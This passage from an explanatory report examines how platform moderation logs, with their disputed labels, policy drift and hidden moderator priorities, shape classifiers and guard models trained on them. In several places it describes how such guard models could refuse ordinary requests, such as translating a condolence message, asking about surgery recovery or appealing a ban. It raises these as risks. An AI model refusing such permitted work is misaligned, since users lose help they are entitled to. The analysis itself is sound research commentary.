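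A shortage of Arabic-speaking moderators could have left such mistakes uncorrected. Users appealed the restrictions on their accounts in 67% of cases, but only 16 succeeded. The others were refused or received no reply, and the figures don't show how often a person looked at the appeal.

The study can't establish how often Facebook wrongly removes Arabic posts. Participants came through one researcher's Facebook account or from people who shared the invitation, and 93% considered Facebook highly biased. Someone who thought a removal was fair had little reason to take part. The study also had no comparison group of Hebrew posts, or of Arabic posts that Facebook had kept, so the results don't show whether Facebook treated Arabic and Hebrew posts differently.

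In a developer's training data, all 448 of these posts would be examples of "remove". A classifier could easily learn from them to link removal with the names of Palestinian groups and leaders, and with words such as *shahid*. Used as a guard model, it might then block a request to translate a condolence message or summarise an obituary. If Arabic speakers relabelled the posts, about half the labels would change, but the developer would still have to decide whose reading of the terrorism rule to use.

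### Whose posts come down

Unequal removal rates are hard to interpret without seeing the removed posts. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 social media users. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported more removals of posts and accounts than other participants, but the removed content differed greatly between the groups.

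Conservative participants often described losing posts that platforms considered offensive, hateful or misleading, including posts about Covid. Transgender participants described losing posts about being transgender or queer, as well as posts that followed the site's guidelines but that platforms had classified as adult. Black participants often described losing posts about racism or racial justice.

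More frequent rule-breaking may account for much of conservatives' higher removal rate. Haimson and colleagues review two studies of YouTube comments. The first found heavier moderation under right-leaning videos, but hate speech, misinformation and extreme partisanship explained the difference. The follow-up found that comments under left- and right-leaning videos were equally likely to be moderated. A Tech Policy Press review, *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?*, also found little empirical evidence that platforms moderate conservatives too heavily.

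For transgender and Black users, ease of detection is a more plausible explanation. A rule against nudity is easier to enforce if software treats all nudity alike, including pictures of surgery that the rules allow. Automated tools can also score "queer" as toxic when people use it to describe themselves. Biased user reports could add to the problem. The survey results could occur even if no platform deliberately singled these groups out.

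However, the contrast between the groups is less certain than it looks, because the survey relied on what people remembered and chose to describe. Unlike in the Twitter and Facebook studies, no independent annotators checked the deleted posts against the rules. Some conservatives also believe their posts broke no rule.

Later work supports the finding about marginalised groups but adds little on how large the difference is. *Moderating online content increases accountability, can harm some platform users*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes a study of Reddit and the streaming site Twitch. The study found that moderated content from racial and gender minorities and queer people often complied with site policies. Hindi (2024), writing for the same school, describes research on public comments about Instagram's removal of posts showing two transgender users shirtless.

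A developer could remove users' identities from a log and still pass these differences on to a model. If platforms remove many permissible posts about racism or gender transition, the subject itself predicts removal. The model might then refuse a question about recovering from transition surgery, even with no information about who is asking.

### What platforms give as their reasons

Platforms' own explanations might help to separate these causes. Platforms file these explanations, called statements of reasons, in the European Union's DSA Transparency Database. But *Automated Transparency* (2024) estimates that over 99.8% of the statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms rather than a law, so they mostly record how companies enforce their contracts with users.

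Platforms often don't identify the rule they applied when they delete a post. The reporting form requires them to choose one of seventeen categories for each decision, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) shows that the categories overlap. For example, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which other categories also cover. Since every breach of a specific rule also breaches the terms, a platform can choose this vague category without reporting anything false. The paper suggests that the form's design is partly responsible for vague reporting, though it can't rule out that companies prefer to be vague.

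Even when a platform cites a specific part of its terms, that might not explain the removal. Ranucci and colleagues cite an earlier study of moderation in Germany, which found that written terms accounted for only a fraction of one platform's removals. Hidden priorities could explain some of the others, but researchers can't use the database to look for them because it doesn't include the deleted posts.

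The information on automation is also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements that eight platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok described 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram described none of theirs that way, although their separate transparency reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual and reported making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. A developer could not rely on the automation field to separate automated decisions from human ones.

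The researchers also compared the number of decisions in the database with the totals in the platforms' own reports. The figures below cover actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should match.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
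| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Different counting methods may explain some of these gaps, and Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate. Actions missing from both would go unnoticed. Training data drawn from the database would still include far more of Facebook's decisions than YouTube's, for reasons unrelated to how much each platform removes.

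Platforms' claims about accuracy need similar caution. YouTube reported that its automated systems had a recall of 99.96% for advertisements but 0.15% for users' content, meaning that they caught almost none of the violations there. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall of 52%. Facebook's figures can both be true after rounding, because violations are so rare that a system can miss half of them and still be right about nearly every post.

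The database also doesn't show how much legal risk matters. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law and their own rules, they report only the breach of their rules. Only Snapchat systematically used the field for marking such cases, and it marked 28.9% of its terms-based decisions as also involving illegal content. If other platforms are similar, many removals that the database records as purely contractual also involved illegal content. A developer who used only the removals with a recorded legal ground to teach a model what is illegal would then miss most removals of illegal content.

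## How often moderators disagree and what the log records as truth

Reddit's moderation logs name the moderator behind each action, so they show when two moderators of the same community contradicted each other. Alipour and colleagues used them to study disagreement in 24 subreddits over five years, ending in November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT might have begun to change how moderators work. Their data contains about 4.3 million approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. All 24 subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, and most deal with politics or controversial subjects, so the results may not hold for the rest of Reddit.

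### Disputes in Reddit's logs

A comment counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took conflicting actions on it. Disputed comments account for 578,000 actions, or 13.5% of the total. The paper describes this as one in seven cases, but the share of comments must be lower. Every disputed comment has at least two actions, so at most 289,000 comments were disputed, or about 8% of the 3.7 million in the data.

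Some of these may not be real disagreements. Many of the comments are in the log because moderators reviewed whole threads, and moderators sometimes remove all of a thread's comments temporarily and then reinstate them. If a different moderator reinstates them, the comments would count as disputed.

It's unclear how many disputes involve bots, because the paper gives two figures that it doesn't reconcile. It reports that 54% of the disputed actions come from disputes involving only human moderators, and that 87% of disputed sequences start with a bot and end with a human. Bots' share of disputes could be anything from under half to around nine in ten.

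When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time, whereas humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. In 93% of the sequences where a human followed a bot, the human approved a comment the bot had just removed. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots. But these figures cover only decisions that somebody reversed, so they don't show what share of all bot removals were mistakes.

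Some removals were clearly mistakes. AutoModerator, Reddit's rule-based bot, removed a comment about body fat because its author used "europoor", a joking word for Europeans that was in a filter for racism. It removed another because "entrenched" contains "tren", a string in a filter that enforced a ban on transgender topics. In political subreddits, filters removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot...", and human moderators rarely objected. They may have wanted a strict filter, or they may not have checked, and the log would look the same in both cases.

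Many disputes are about what a user meant. Trolling makes up almost 10% of the disputed cases with a usable reason, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Disputes are also relatively common over brigading, in which users of one subreddit go to another to disrupt it, and over doxxing, which means publishing someone's private information.

When one human moderator overruled another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The paper concludes that experts correct their less experienced colleagues. That may be right, but 51 days is a small gap in a group where some people had been moderating since 2012, and newer moderators could still have overruled longer-serving ones in many cases. Long-serving moderators may also have more authority without having better judgement.

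Alipour and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict the final decision. They sampled 1,000 comments from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers approved and removed. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The table shows macro-F1 scores, which weight both labels equally, for three of the six models. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing on evenly split labels would score about 0.5.

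| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

The models did no better than guessing on disputes between human moderators, and just as badly on bot decisions that nobody had disputed. A bot may remove a comment because its author's account is too new, which the text doesn't show, and some of these undisputed decisions may be filter mistakes that no human saw. The models did better on disputes involving bots, since most ended with a human restoring a comment that a filter had wrongly removed.

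The paper suggests that better models may not help much with disputed cases. Its test scores are weak evidence for this, because the models it tested are well behind today's best. But those models also had neither the rest of the thread nor the user's history, and a better model would still lack that information.

### Disagreement that the log misses

Moderators can only overrule decisions they notice. *Venire* reports that a moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions, said the rest of the team is very rarely aware of a colleague's decision. Asking several moderators about the same comments is a better way to measure disagreement than counting overruled decisions.

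*Venire* reviews the only two studies its authors knew of that had measured how often moderators disagree, each in a large discussion subreddit. Moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and on 13% of 134 in the other. Their judgements differed from what had happened to the comments on Reddit 26% to 28% of the time. These rates are well above the 8% ceiling in the public logs, although the subreddits were different and the comments may have been harder than average.

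Disagreement between moderators limits a classifier's measured accuracy. If two moderators disagree on 23% of comments, a model that copied one of them perfectly would agree with the other on only 77%.

Moderators may also disagree with their own team's earlier decisions. In *Automating News Comment Moderation with Limited Resources* (Shekhar, Pranjić and colleagues, 2020), moderators at the Croatian newspaper 24sata reviewed about 350 reader comments. They would now allow 120 of the 244 comments that the newspaper had blocked, and block 19 of the 101 that it had allowed. The researchers had picked comments on which a classifier disagreed with the original decision, so the error rate for the whole archive is probably much lower.

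The moderators also cited a different rule for 81 of the 124 comments they still wanted to block, so recorded reasons can be as inconsistent as the decisions. 24sata's rules overlap, so an insult could fall under vulgarity, abuse or hate speech.

At the Polish site Wykop, five of the 14 moderators independently judge each post that users report, and the majority decides whether to remove it (Kołos, Okulska and colleagues, 2023, *BAN-PL*). The company says that three-to-two votes are rare, but gives no figures.

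Three of these moderators also judged 134 tweets labeled harmful in a Polish benchmark for cyberbullying detection. They called only about 40% of them offensive, though they agreed with each other moderately well, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Part of the gap between their judgments and the benchmark's labels may come from missing context, because the moderators saw each tweet on its own and normally see the whole discussion. Kołos and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between Wykop's policy and the guidelines that professional annotators usually follow. If they are right, a model trained on Wykop's decisions would allow many posts that a model trained on the benchmark would block, even if both had learned their labels perfectly.

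### When the rules or the staff change

Standards also change within one publication. The table shows how many comments 24sata blocked in each year.

| Year | Comments | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.05 million | 724 | 0.02% |
| 2016 | 3.19 million | 98,487 | 3.1% |
| 2017 | 2.80 million | 134,080 | 4.8% |
| 2018 | 2.52 million | 156,083 | 6.2% |
| 2019 (part) | 0.82 million | 63,972 | 7.8% |

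The share of comments that the newspaper deleted rose more than a hundredfold in a year, but its readers did not become that much ruder. Ljubešić, Erjavec and Fišer (2018), in *Datasets of Slovene and Croatian Moderated News Comments*, trace the rise to an internal decision to moderate more strictly. The newspaper also went from one moderator to two around then. At Slovenia's public broadcaster, which the paper describes as bound by a stricter and more stable code of conduct, the share of deleted comments changed little between 2010 and 2017.

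More than half of 24sata's 21.5 million archived comments date from before 2016. A developer who trained on the whole archive would label insults from 2015 "keep" and similar insults from 2018 "remove". The model would learn a mixture of two policies that the newspaper never applied at the same time.

Shekhar and colleagues avoided this by training only on comments from 2019. Their best classifier was 80% accurate on other comments from that year, but accuracy fell steadily on older ones, to 72% for 2016.

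How often moderators apply a particular rule can change just as abruptly. Večernji List, another Croatian daily, blocked 169 comments as threats in 2017 and 8,076 in 2018. At 24sata the number rose only from 185 to 254. Večernji List's moderators probably started using the category differently, though the newspaper may have received a wave of threats.

A classifier's accuracy can decline because moderators change what they consider abusive or because people change what they write. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) distinguish these two kinds of change in *No Time Like the Present*. They studied 256,000 comments submitted to a German newspaper whose staff check every comment before publication, so "keep" always means that somebody approved the comment. They trained one classifier on comments from before the test period and another on the same number of comments spread over the whole period.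 In June 2020, the first had an F1 score of 0.47 and the second 0.57.

The researchers mostly blame the pandemic, which filled the comments with words such as "corona" and "lockdown" that were not in the first classifier's training data. This explanation is supported by their finding that classifiers trained on later comments lost little or no accuracy on earlier ones, presumably because people kept using the old words. If the moderators' criteria had changed, there should have been errors in both directions. These classifiers only counted words and short phrases, so a modern language model would probably handle new vocabulary better. It would still need new decisions, or a new written policy, to learn that the criteria had changed.

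Developers can retrain moderation models when policies change, but *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the models can lose earlier abilities as they adapt. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing decided cases in a library outside the model. The developer can then update the library instead of the model when the policy changes, but someone still has to find the old decisions that no longer apply.

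Replacing moderators' labels with scores from an automated tool doesn't guarantee stability either. The same review cites a finding that scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models researchers were using it to compare.

### Error, ambiguity and different norms

A developer who finds conflicting labels has to work out why they conflict, because the remedy depends on the cause. The removal of "entrenched" was an error that no moderator would defend, so the developer can just correct the label.

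Other labels conflict because the text doesn't contain enough information. One reader of 24sata wrote, "What's the problem? The person in question lived and worked under that symbol." The comment looks harmless until one knows that the symbol was probably a swastika. On Reddit, moderators disagreed over a comment that read "I had my doubts, but after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment" before removing it. A classifier that Alipour and colleagues trained on other comments estimated only about a 7% chance of removal. More votes on the isolated text would not help much. The developer needs the thread, because without it a model may learn to rely on some accidental feature of the wording.

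Sometimes moderators with all the context still disagree because they have different norms. 24sata's rules prohibit the "citation of abusive comments", which could cover the comment about the man on the bus who used a slur. OpenAI's labelling instructions would exempt it. Two careful people could give the bus comment opposite labels without either making a mistake. Norms can also differ within a team. One moderator who tried *Venire* pointed out that some people would take being called a Marxist as an insult and others wouldn't mind.

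Differences in norms can conceal priorities that a developer would not want to copy. Ljubešić and colleagues classified 100 random deleted comments from each of their two sites. At the Slovenian broadcaster, the largest category was disrespect, and most of the targets were the broadcaster, its journalists or the people running the comment section. At 24sata, the targets were more often marginalised groups. 24sata has a written rule against arguing with its administrators. The paper describes the Slovenian moderators as deleting hate speech, irrelevant comments and spam, but doesn't reproduce the broadcaster's full code. If the code has no rule like 24sata's, these deletions reflect a hidden priority, and a model trained on them might learn to treat criticism of the broadcaster as abuse.

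A log alone rarely shows why moderators disagreed, but a small experiment could. If a moderator reverses a decision when shown the same material again, one of the two decisions was probably an error. If moderators agree once they see the thread, the comment was ambiguous on its own. If they still disagree and each is consistent across many similar comments, they probably have different norms.

### Choosing the label

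Most classifiers need one label per comment, so whoever prepares the data has to settle the disputes. For example, a word filter might remove the bus comment, mod_17 might confirm the removal, and a more senior moderator might later approve the comment.

If the first action sets the label, the label is "remove". Labeling a whole log this way would mostly teach the model to copy the word filters, since bots' first actions in disputes are nearly always removals. Filters are also easy to imitate because they depend only on the words. The model could learn to treat "europoor" and perhaps even "entrenched" as grounds for removal, although human moderators had already corrected such mistakes.

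Alipour and colleagues use the last action as the label because it is the decision that lasted, so the bus comment is labeled "keep". This corrects the filter's mistakes wherever a human looked, but a mistake that nobody noticed also becomes a label. The model would also learn the preferences of whoever tends to make the final decision. If that is often one senior moderator with unusual views on racism, the model would present those views as the community's.

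A majority vote would give "remove" if the filter counts as a voter, and a tie if it doesn't. Majority voting works poorly on ordinary logs because most decisions have only one vote. The votes aren't independent either, since a second moderator often acts only because the first one seems to have been wrong. Wykop's independent votes suit majority voting much better and reduce the influence of any one moderator's errors.

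Even so, the result can depend on who votes. If 60% of a large team would remove the bus comment, a majority of three randomly chosen moderators would vote to remove it about 65% of the time, and a majority of five about 68% of the time. A five-person vote would therefore go the other way in nearly a third of cases, and the label would record only the winning side.

Some researchers discard disputed comments, which avoids choosing which decision to treat as correct but changes what the model learns about. In Alipour and colleagues' data, comments that moderators handled under rules about suicide make up 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Training data limited to undisputed cases would include hardly any such comments, although an assistant has to respond to people in distress.

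Dataset makers can also change the labels. Moderators had removed more than half of the posts in the Wykop dataset's harmful class under the broad heading "inappropriate". Kołos and colleagues used a classifier to select which posts under that heading were harmful enough to include. The labels on those posts therefore depend on both the moderators' decision and the classifier's output.

### Keeping the disagreement

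A developer can also treat disagreement as information and keep every vote. The simplest method is to train on the share of moderators who would remove a comment, which is 0.6 for the bus comment. The developer can then tell uncertain cases from clear ones and send the uncertain ones to a person. But a share doesn't show who disagreed, and it requires several votes per comment.

*Jury Learning* (2022) trains a model to predict how each person in the training data would rate a text. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, and the model combines its members' predicted ratings. In a test on toxic comments, the predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined ratings. People who used the system chose more diverse juries, which changed the classification of 14% of the comments. The system can also find the smallest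 change in the jury that would reverse a decision, so a developer could see whether the verdict on the bus comment depends on including people who have been called the slur.

The method doesn't settle whose norms should count. It turns that question into an explicit choice, which a majority label hides.

*Venire* applies the same idea to moderators. Its model takes a comment and a moderator's identity and predicts that person's decision. Because it learns from many decisions by each moderator, it can work with logs that contain only one vote per comment. When it predicts that moderators would disagree, it recommends that a panel decide.

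The researchers simulated these panels with people who were not moderators. A second person reviewed each selected comment, and a third broke any tie. On a large dataset of toxicity ratings, sending just over 30% of the comments to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, 34 online workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, and each training comment had only one label. Panels in that test had to review about 60% of the comments to achieve the same result. The model was 62% accurate at predicting which comments would divide people, about as accurate as the workers.

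Selecting the most divisive comments did little to improve consistency, because when opinion is almost evenly split, a panel of three is nearly as likely to side with the minority as with the majority. Selection worked better when it targeted comments where the first person's decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted.

Real logs are harder to learn from than these simulations because moderators choose their own cases. A moderator who handles only flagrant insults will remove nearly everything and look stricter than a colleague who handles borderline comments. *Venire*'s model can't fully separate a moderator's standards from their choice of cases. Measuring how much this matters would require asking moderators to judge comments they would normally skip.

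Extra votes also take volunteers' time. Most of the eight moderators interviewed for *Venire* wanted more consistent decisions, but five were concerned about the workload. One said that a post is effectively dead if a decision takes three days. Another, with a full-time job and a child, doubted that building consensus was always worth the effort.

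## Experiments with classifiers trained on moderators' decisions

Researchers can find out what a model learns from moderators' decisions by training a model on them and examining it. For *Decoding the Rule Book*, four researchers trained a separate classifier for each large subreddit covered by *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), a study of removed comments collected in 2016 and 2017. Each classifier learned from equal numbers of removed and kept comments in its own subreddit, typically about 18,000 in total.

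### How the classifier scores a phrase

Most classifiers give a verdict on a whole comment without showing which words led to it. This one can also score a phrase on its own, because of the way it learns. During training, the software cuts a random stretch of words out of each comment. The model looks at the stretch and the remainder separately, and gives each a number for how strongly it points to removal. It then adds the numbers, a and b, and converts the sum into a probability:

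P(removed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)).

Training adjusts the model until this probability matches the moderators' decisions as closely as possible. The model scores each piece separately, without access to the other, so each score has to be meaningful on its own. After training, the researchers can enter a phrase alone and leave out b.

The comment about the man on the bus can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If "called my sister a [slur]" gets 2 and the rest of the comment gets −0.5, the sum is 1.5 and the probability of removal is 0.82. For the phrase alone, the probability is 0.88. A high score for a phrase therefore doesn't mean that moderators remove every comment containing it, because the rest of a comment can lower the total.

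The researchers scored tens of thousands of phrases, up to nine words long, for 60 subreddits. A score near 0.5 means the phrase is of little use in predicting whether moderators will remove a comment.

| Phrase | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| "Asian man" | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
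| "Trump" | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

"Russian" scores high in r/politics because users there accused each other of being Russian spies. It's less clear why "Asian man" scores 0.96 in r/Games. Moderators may have been removing racist jokes or arguments that had nothing to do with games. Either way, the classifier has learned to treat an ordinary description of a person as a strong sign of a bad comment.

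A group of phrases including "are you a" and "you must be a" scores high, averaging 0.64 across subreddits, presumably because the next word is often an insult. The same words also begin many harmless questions.

### The log predicts removals better than the rules do

The researchers then compared several models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. F1 combines the share of removed comments that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random removed comment above a random kept one, so guessing gives 0.5. BERT is an older language model that researchers often adapt into classifiers.

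| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on the subreddit's own removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase-scoring model, whole comment | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Phrase-scoring model, three words at a time | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| BERT trained on 60 subreddits' removals combined | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

ChatGPT's F1 scores are worse than they look, because a model that flagged every comment would score 0.67 if moderators had removed half of the test comments, as in the training data. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, scored only 0.18.

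So the removals contain regularities that ChatGPT could not work out from the written rules. We would expect this if moderators had hidden priorities, but the comparison doesn't prove that they did. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether moderators would delete the comment when they gave it the subreddit's name, but whether the rules prohibited the comment when they gave it the rules. ChatGPT could have answered the second question correctly and still been marked wrong, because moderators leave up many comments that break the rules. The researchers also downloaded the rules through Reddit's interface, probably years after the removals, and some subreddits may have rewritten them since. A current model would probably do better with the same information.

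The three-word result is more worrying for anyone who plans to train on a log. A model limited to three consecutive words at a time still ranks comments correctly 83% of the time, compared with 90% for one that uses the whole comment. Much of what predicts removal is therefore in the wording, and a classifier can do well without capturing what a comment means. No three consecutive words of the bus comment reveal that its author is condemning the slur.

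### Norms that the rules don't mention

In r/fantasyfootball, a subreddit about picking imaginary teams of real players, ChatGPT scored 0.48 when given the rules, and the trained BERT model scored 0.82. Phrases such as "should I use" and "thinking about starting" predicted removal there, which reflects a written rule against separate threads about a user's own team. People use these phrases when they want advice about their team. The dataset doesn't show which thread a comment came from, so a classifier can only learn to penalise requests for advice, even in threads where the rule allows them.

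The pattern in r/Games looks more like a hidden priority. Names of games and companies scored unusually high. When the researchers read the comments behind these scores, they found that moderators had often removed them for criticising game companies, which the rules against low-quality and uncivil comments don't obviously cover. The researchers suppose that moderators thought the comments added nothing to the discussion. That may be right, since a popular gaming forum must attract many repetitive complaints, but the researchers don't report how many comments they read or how often moderators left similar criticism up. A guard model trained on these removals could block a customer's request for help writing a complaint to a game company.

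Chandrasekharan and colleagues had looked for unwritten norms differently, by training 100 simpler classifiers, one per subreddit, with an average F1 of 0.71. They then used every classifier to predict whether its subreddit would remove each removed comment in the collection. When at least 96 classifiers predicted removal, the researchers treated the comment as breaking a norm that holds across most of Reddit. Three people read samples of these comments and identified eight such norms, including bans on personal attacks, racist or homophobic hate speech, and abusing or criticising moderators.

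The researchers also found 36 norms that hold only in one subreddit or in a group of similar ones. In one group of 18 subreddits, the classifiers would remove comments that only say thank you, and in another group of 43, comments that use Wikipedia links to support an argument. Most of the norms do not appear in the subreddits' written rules. A forum may have good reason to remove thank-you notes, since they interest only the person being thanked. But it would be absurd for an assistant to learn to treat gratitude or citing a source as misconduct.

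Some of these norms may not exist, because they were inferred from the classifiers' predictions, and the other subreddits' moderators never saw most of the comments. Moderators also remove whole threads, including harmless comments. Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded more than a million replies to removed comments for this reason, but that would miss some comments in deleted threads. The three readers could not tell what norm was involved in 32 of the 100 groups of comments they examined. The dataset contains no information about why moderators removed a comment (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*).

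*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* reports that about 16 million comments that broke one of the eight widespread norms stayed up in 97 of these subreddits, and that moderators removed just under 5% of all such violations. As a rough estimate, then, about 0.8 million of the 2.8 million removed comments in the collection broke one of these norms. The other 2 million or so must have broken local rules, been offensive only in context, or been removed for reasons unrelated to their content. These make up most of the "remove" examples for a classifier trained on the whole collection.

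### Comments that mention moderators

If moderators dislike criticism of themselves, a classifier might learn to flag any mention of moderation. *Decoding the Rule Book* tested this with the word "mod", short for "moderator". In 12 subreddits, the word alone scored above 0.9. The researchers also had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 sentences that contained "mod" without blaming or criticising moderators. Of the 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50.

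The sentences may have sounded unnatural, which could have affected the result, so the researchers also counted real comments. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" in their data.

Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, seem to contradict this. They studied what Reddit users say about moderators and checked whether moderators had deleted much of it. They collected 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 randomly chosen subreddits in 2017 and 2018. In the average subreddit, only one in 103 of these mentioned moderators.

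Both findings can be true because they concern different proportions. Weld and colleagues measured what share of removals mention moderators. The other study measured what share of comments mentioning moderators had been removed, using data with equal numbers of removed and kept comments. According to *Decoding the Rule Book*, moderators typically remove only about 5% of comments.

In a hypothetical subreddit, users post 100,000 comments and moderators remove 5,000 of them. Fifty of the removed comments (1%, as in Weld and colleagues' data) and 106 of the 95,000 remaining comments mention moderators. To balance the data, a researcher uses all the removed comments and a random 5,000 of the others.

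| Data | Removed comments mentioning moderators | Kept comments mentioning moderators | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 50 | 106 | 32% |
| Balanced sample | 50 | about 6 | about 90% |

Moderators in this subreddit remove a third of the comments that mention them, more than six times the rate for comments in general. Balancing the data raises that share to 90%. The true share could be lower than a third. The removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected amount to only about 1% of all comments in the subreddits they studied. At that rate, 90% in balanced data corresponds to about 9% in practice, which would still be about eight times the overall removal rate.

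A developer who checked the log by listing the most common kinds of removal would probably miss the problem, because so little of the log mentions moderators. But a person who asks an assistant for help appealing a ban has to mention the moderators, and a guard model like those 16 classifiers would block every such request.

Moderators seem to remove attacks on themselves unusually often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* estimates that in 2016 and 2017 they removed 26% of comments that abused or criticised moderators, compared with 4% of those containing misogynistic or vulgar slurs. The 26% figure is uncertain because it depends on a sample of 776 removed comments, few of which can have been about moderators. The difference may also be due more to what moderators notice than to how they judge it, since they presumably read the replies to their own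 announcements, where users complain about them, and miss most of the slurs posted elsewhere.

Some moderation teams approve comments that criticize moderators. Samory grouped the comments that moderators in 49 subreddits had explicitly approved, and found that 11% were about moderation, including some that accused moderators of abusing their power. But these teams had chosen to publish their logs, so they are probably more tolerant of criticism than most.

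### Acceptable comments that the classifiers would remove

Samory also trained classifiers to tell removed comments from unreviewed ones, then tested them on comments that moderators had reviewed. The classifiers used only word counts, with more weight on rarer words. They got 74% right in the median subreddit on the task they were trained for, but this fell to 58% when they had to tell removed comments from approved ones. They classified only 46% of the approved comments as acceptable, so they would have deleted more than half of what moderators had decided to keep.

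The mistakes were mostly on comments that look offensive at first sight, with swearing, sexual references or frequent use of "you". Moderators had reviewed and approved these comments, but the unreviewed comments labelled "keep" were mostly bland and included nothing like them. Training on approved comments instead of unreviewed ones raised accuracy on this task to 66%.

Combining many classifiers doesn't necessarily help. The prevalence study flagged a comment if at least 80 of its 97 subreddit classifiers would remove it. In r/videos, this flagged about a quarter of the comments that moderators had left up, but trained annotators found violations of the eight widespread norms in only about a fifth of those. So about one in five of the comments left up was flagged despite breaking none of these norms. These errors did the study little harm because the researchers wanted to miss as few violations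 as possible and had people check every result they relied on. A developer who used the same classifiers to filter training data without any checking would lose a great deal of harmless text.

Balancing the training data raises all the scores, which probably explains many of these false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce their number.

The results for *Crossmod* (2019), a moderation tool that also combines classifiers trained on past removals, are much better. Four moderators reviewed comments from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers each, and said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments the tool flagged. Part of the difference may be that moderators enforce local rules as well as the eight widespread norms. The comments were also selected at random from ordinary threads, whereas somebody had usually had a reason to look at Samory's approved comments. A tool can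 do well on ordinary threads and still fail on the borderline comments where moderators' judgement matters most.

### Whose judgement the labels contain

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a classifier trained on one group's opinions reproduces them at the expense of another's. The study used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. About ten online workers had rated the toxicity of each comment, and most had given their gender. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a mixture, then tested them on comments not used in training. For the comments that each group considered toxic, the table shows the share that the classifiers caught.

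| Trained on | Caught, by men's ratings | Caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

The classifiers performed almost the same whether they had learned from men's or women's ratings. Both kinds were better at identifying what men considered toxic than what women considered toxic.

In the figures Binns and colleagues report, the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found offensive than of those that men found offensive (false negatives), while false positives were about equally common for both groups. Yet Binns and colleagues call the classifiers arguably unfair to women because they produce more false positives, meaning that they flag comments women did not find offensive. The classifiers may instead be unfair to women because they leave too much up, and a developer who loosened the filter to correct for false positives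 would make this worse.

Women agreed with each other slightly less than men did, and each comment had fewer female raters, so the women's average ratings were probably noisier and harder for any model to predict. The gap may therefore have little to do with what men and women find offensive, and Binns and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about gender from the experiment. The experiment does show that changing the raters need not change the classifier much when the groups mostly agree. Subreddits differ far more, which is why BERT models trained on each subreddit's own removals beat the one trained on all of them combined.

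Dialect is a more serious case, because raters can mistake a way of speaking for hostility. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or by someone who identified as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in.

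*Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2022 study by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. A majority vote would not remove this bias if most of the raters shared it.

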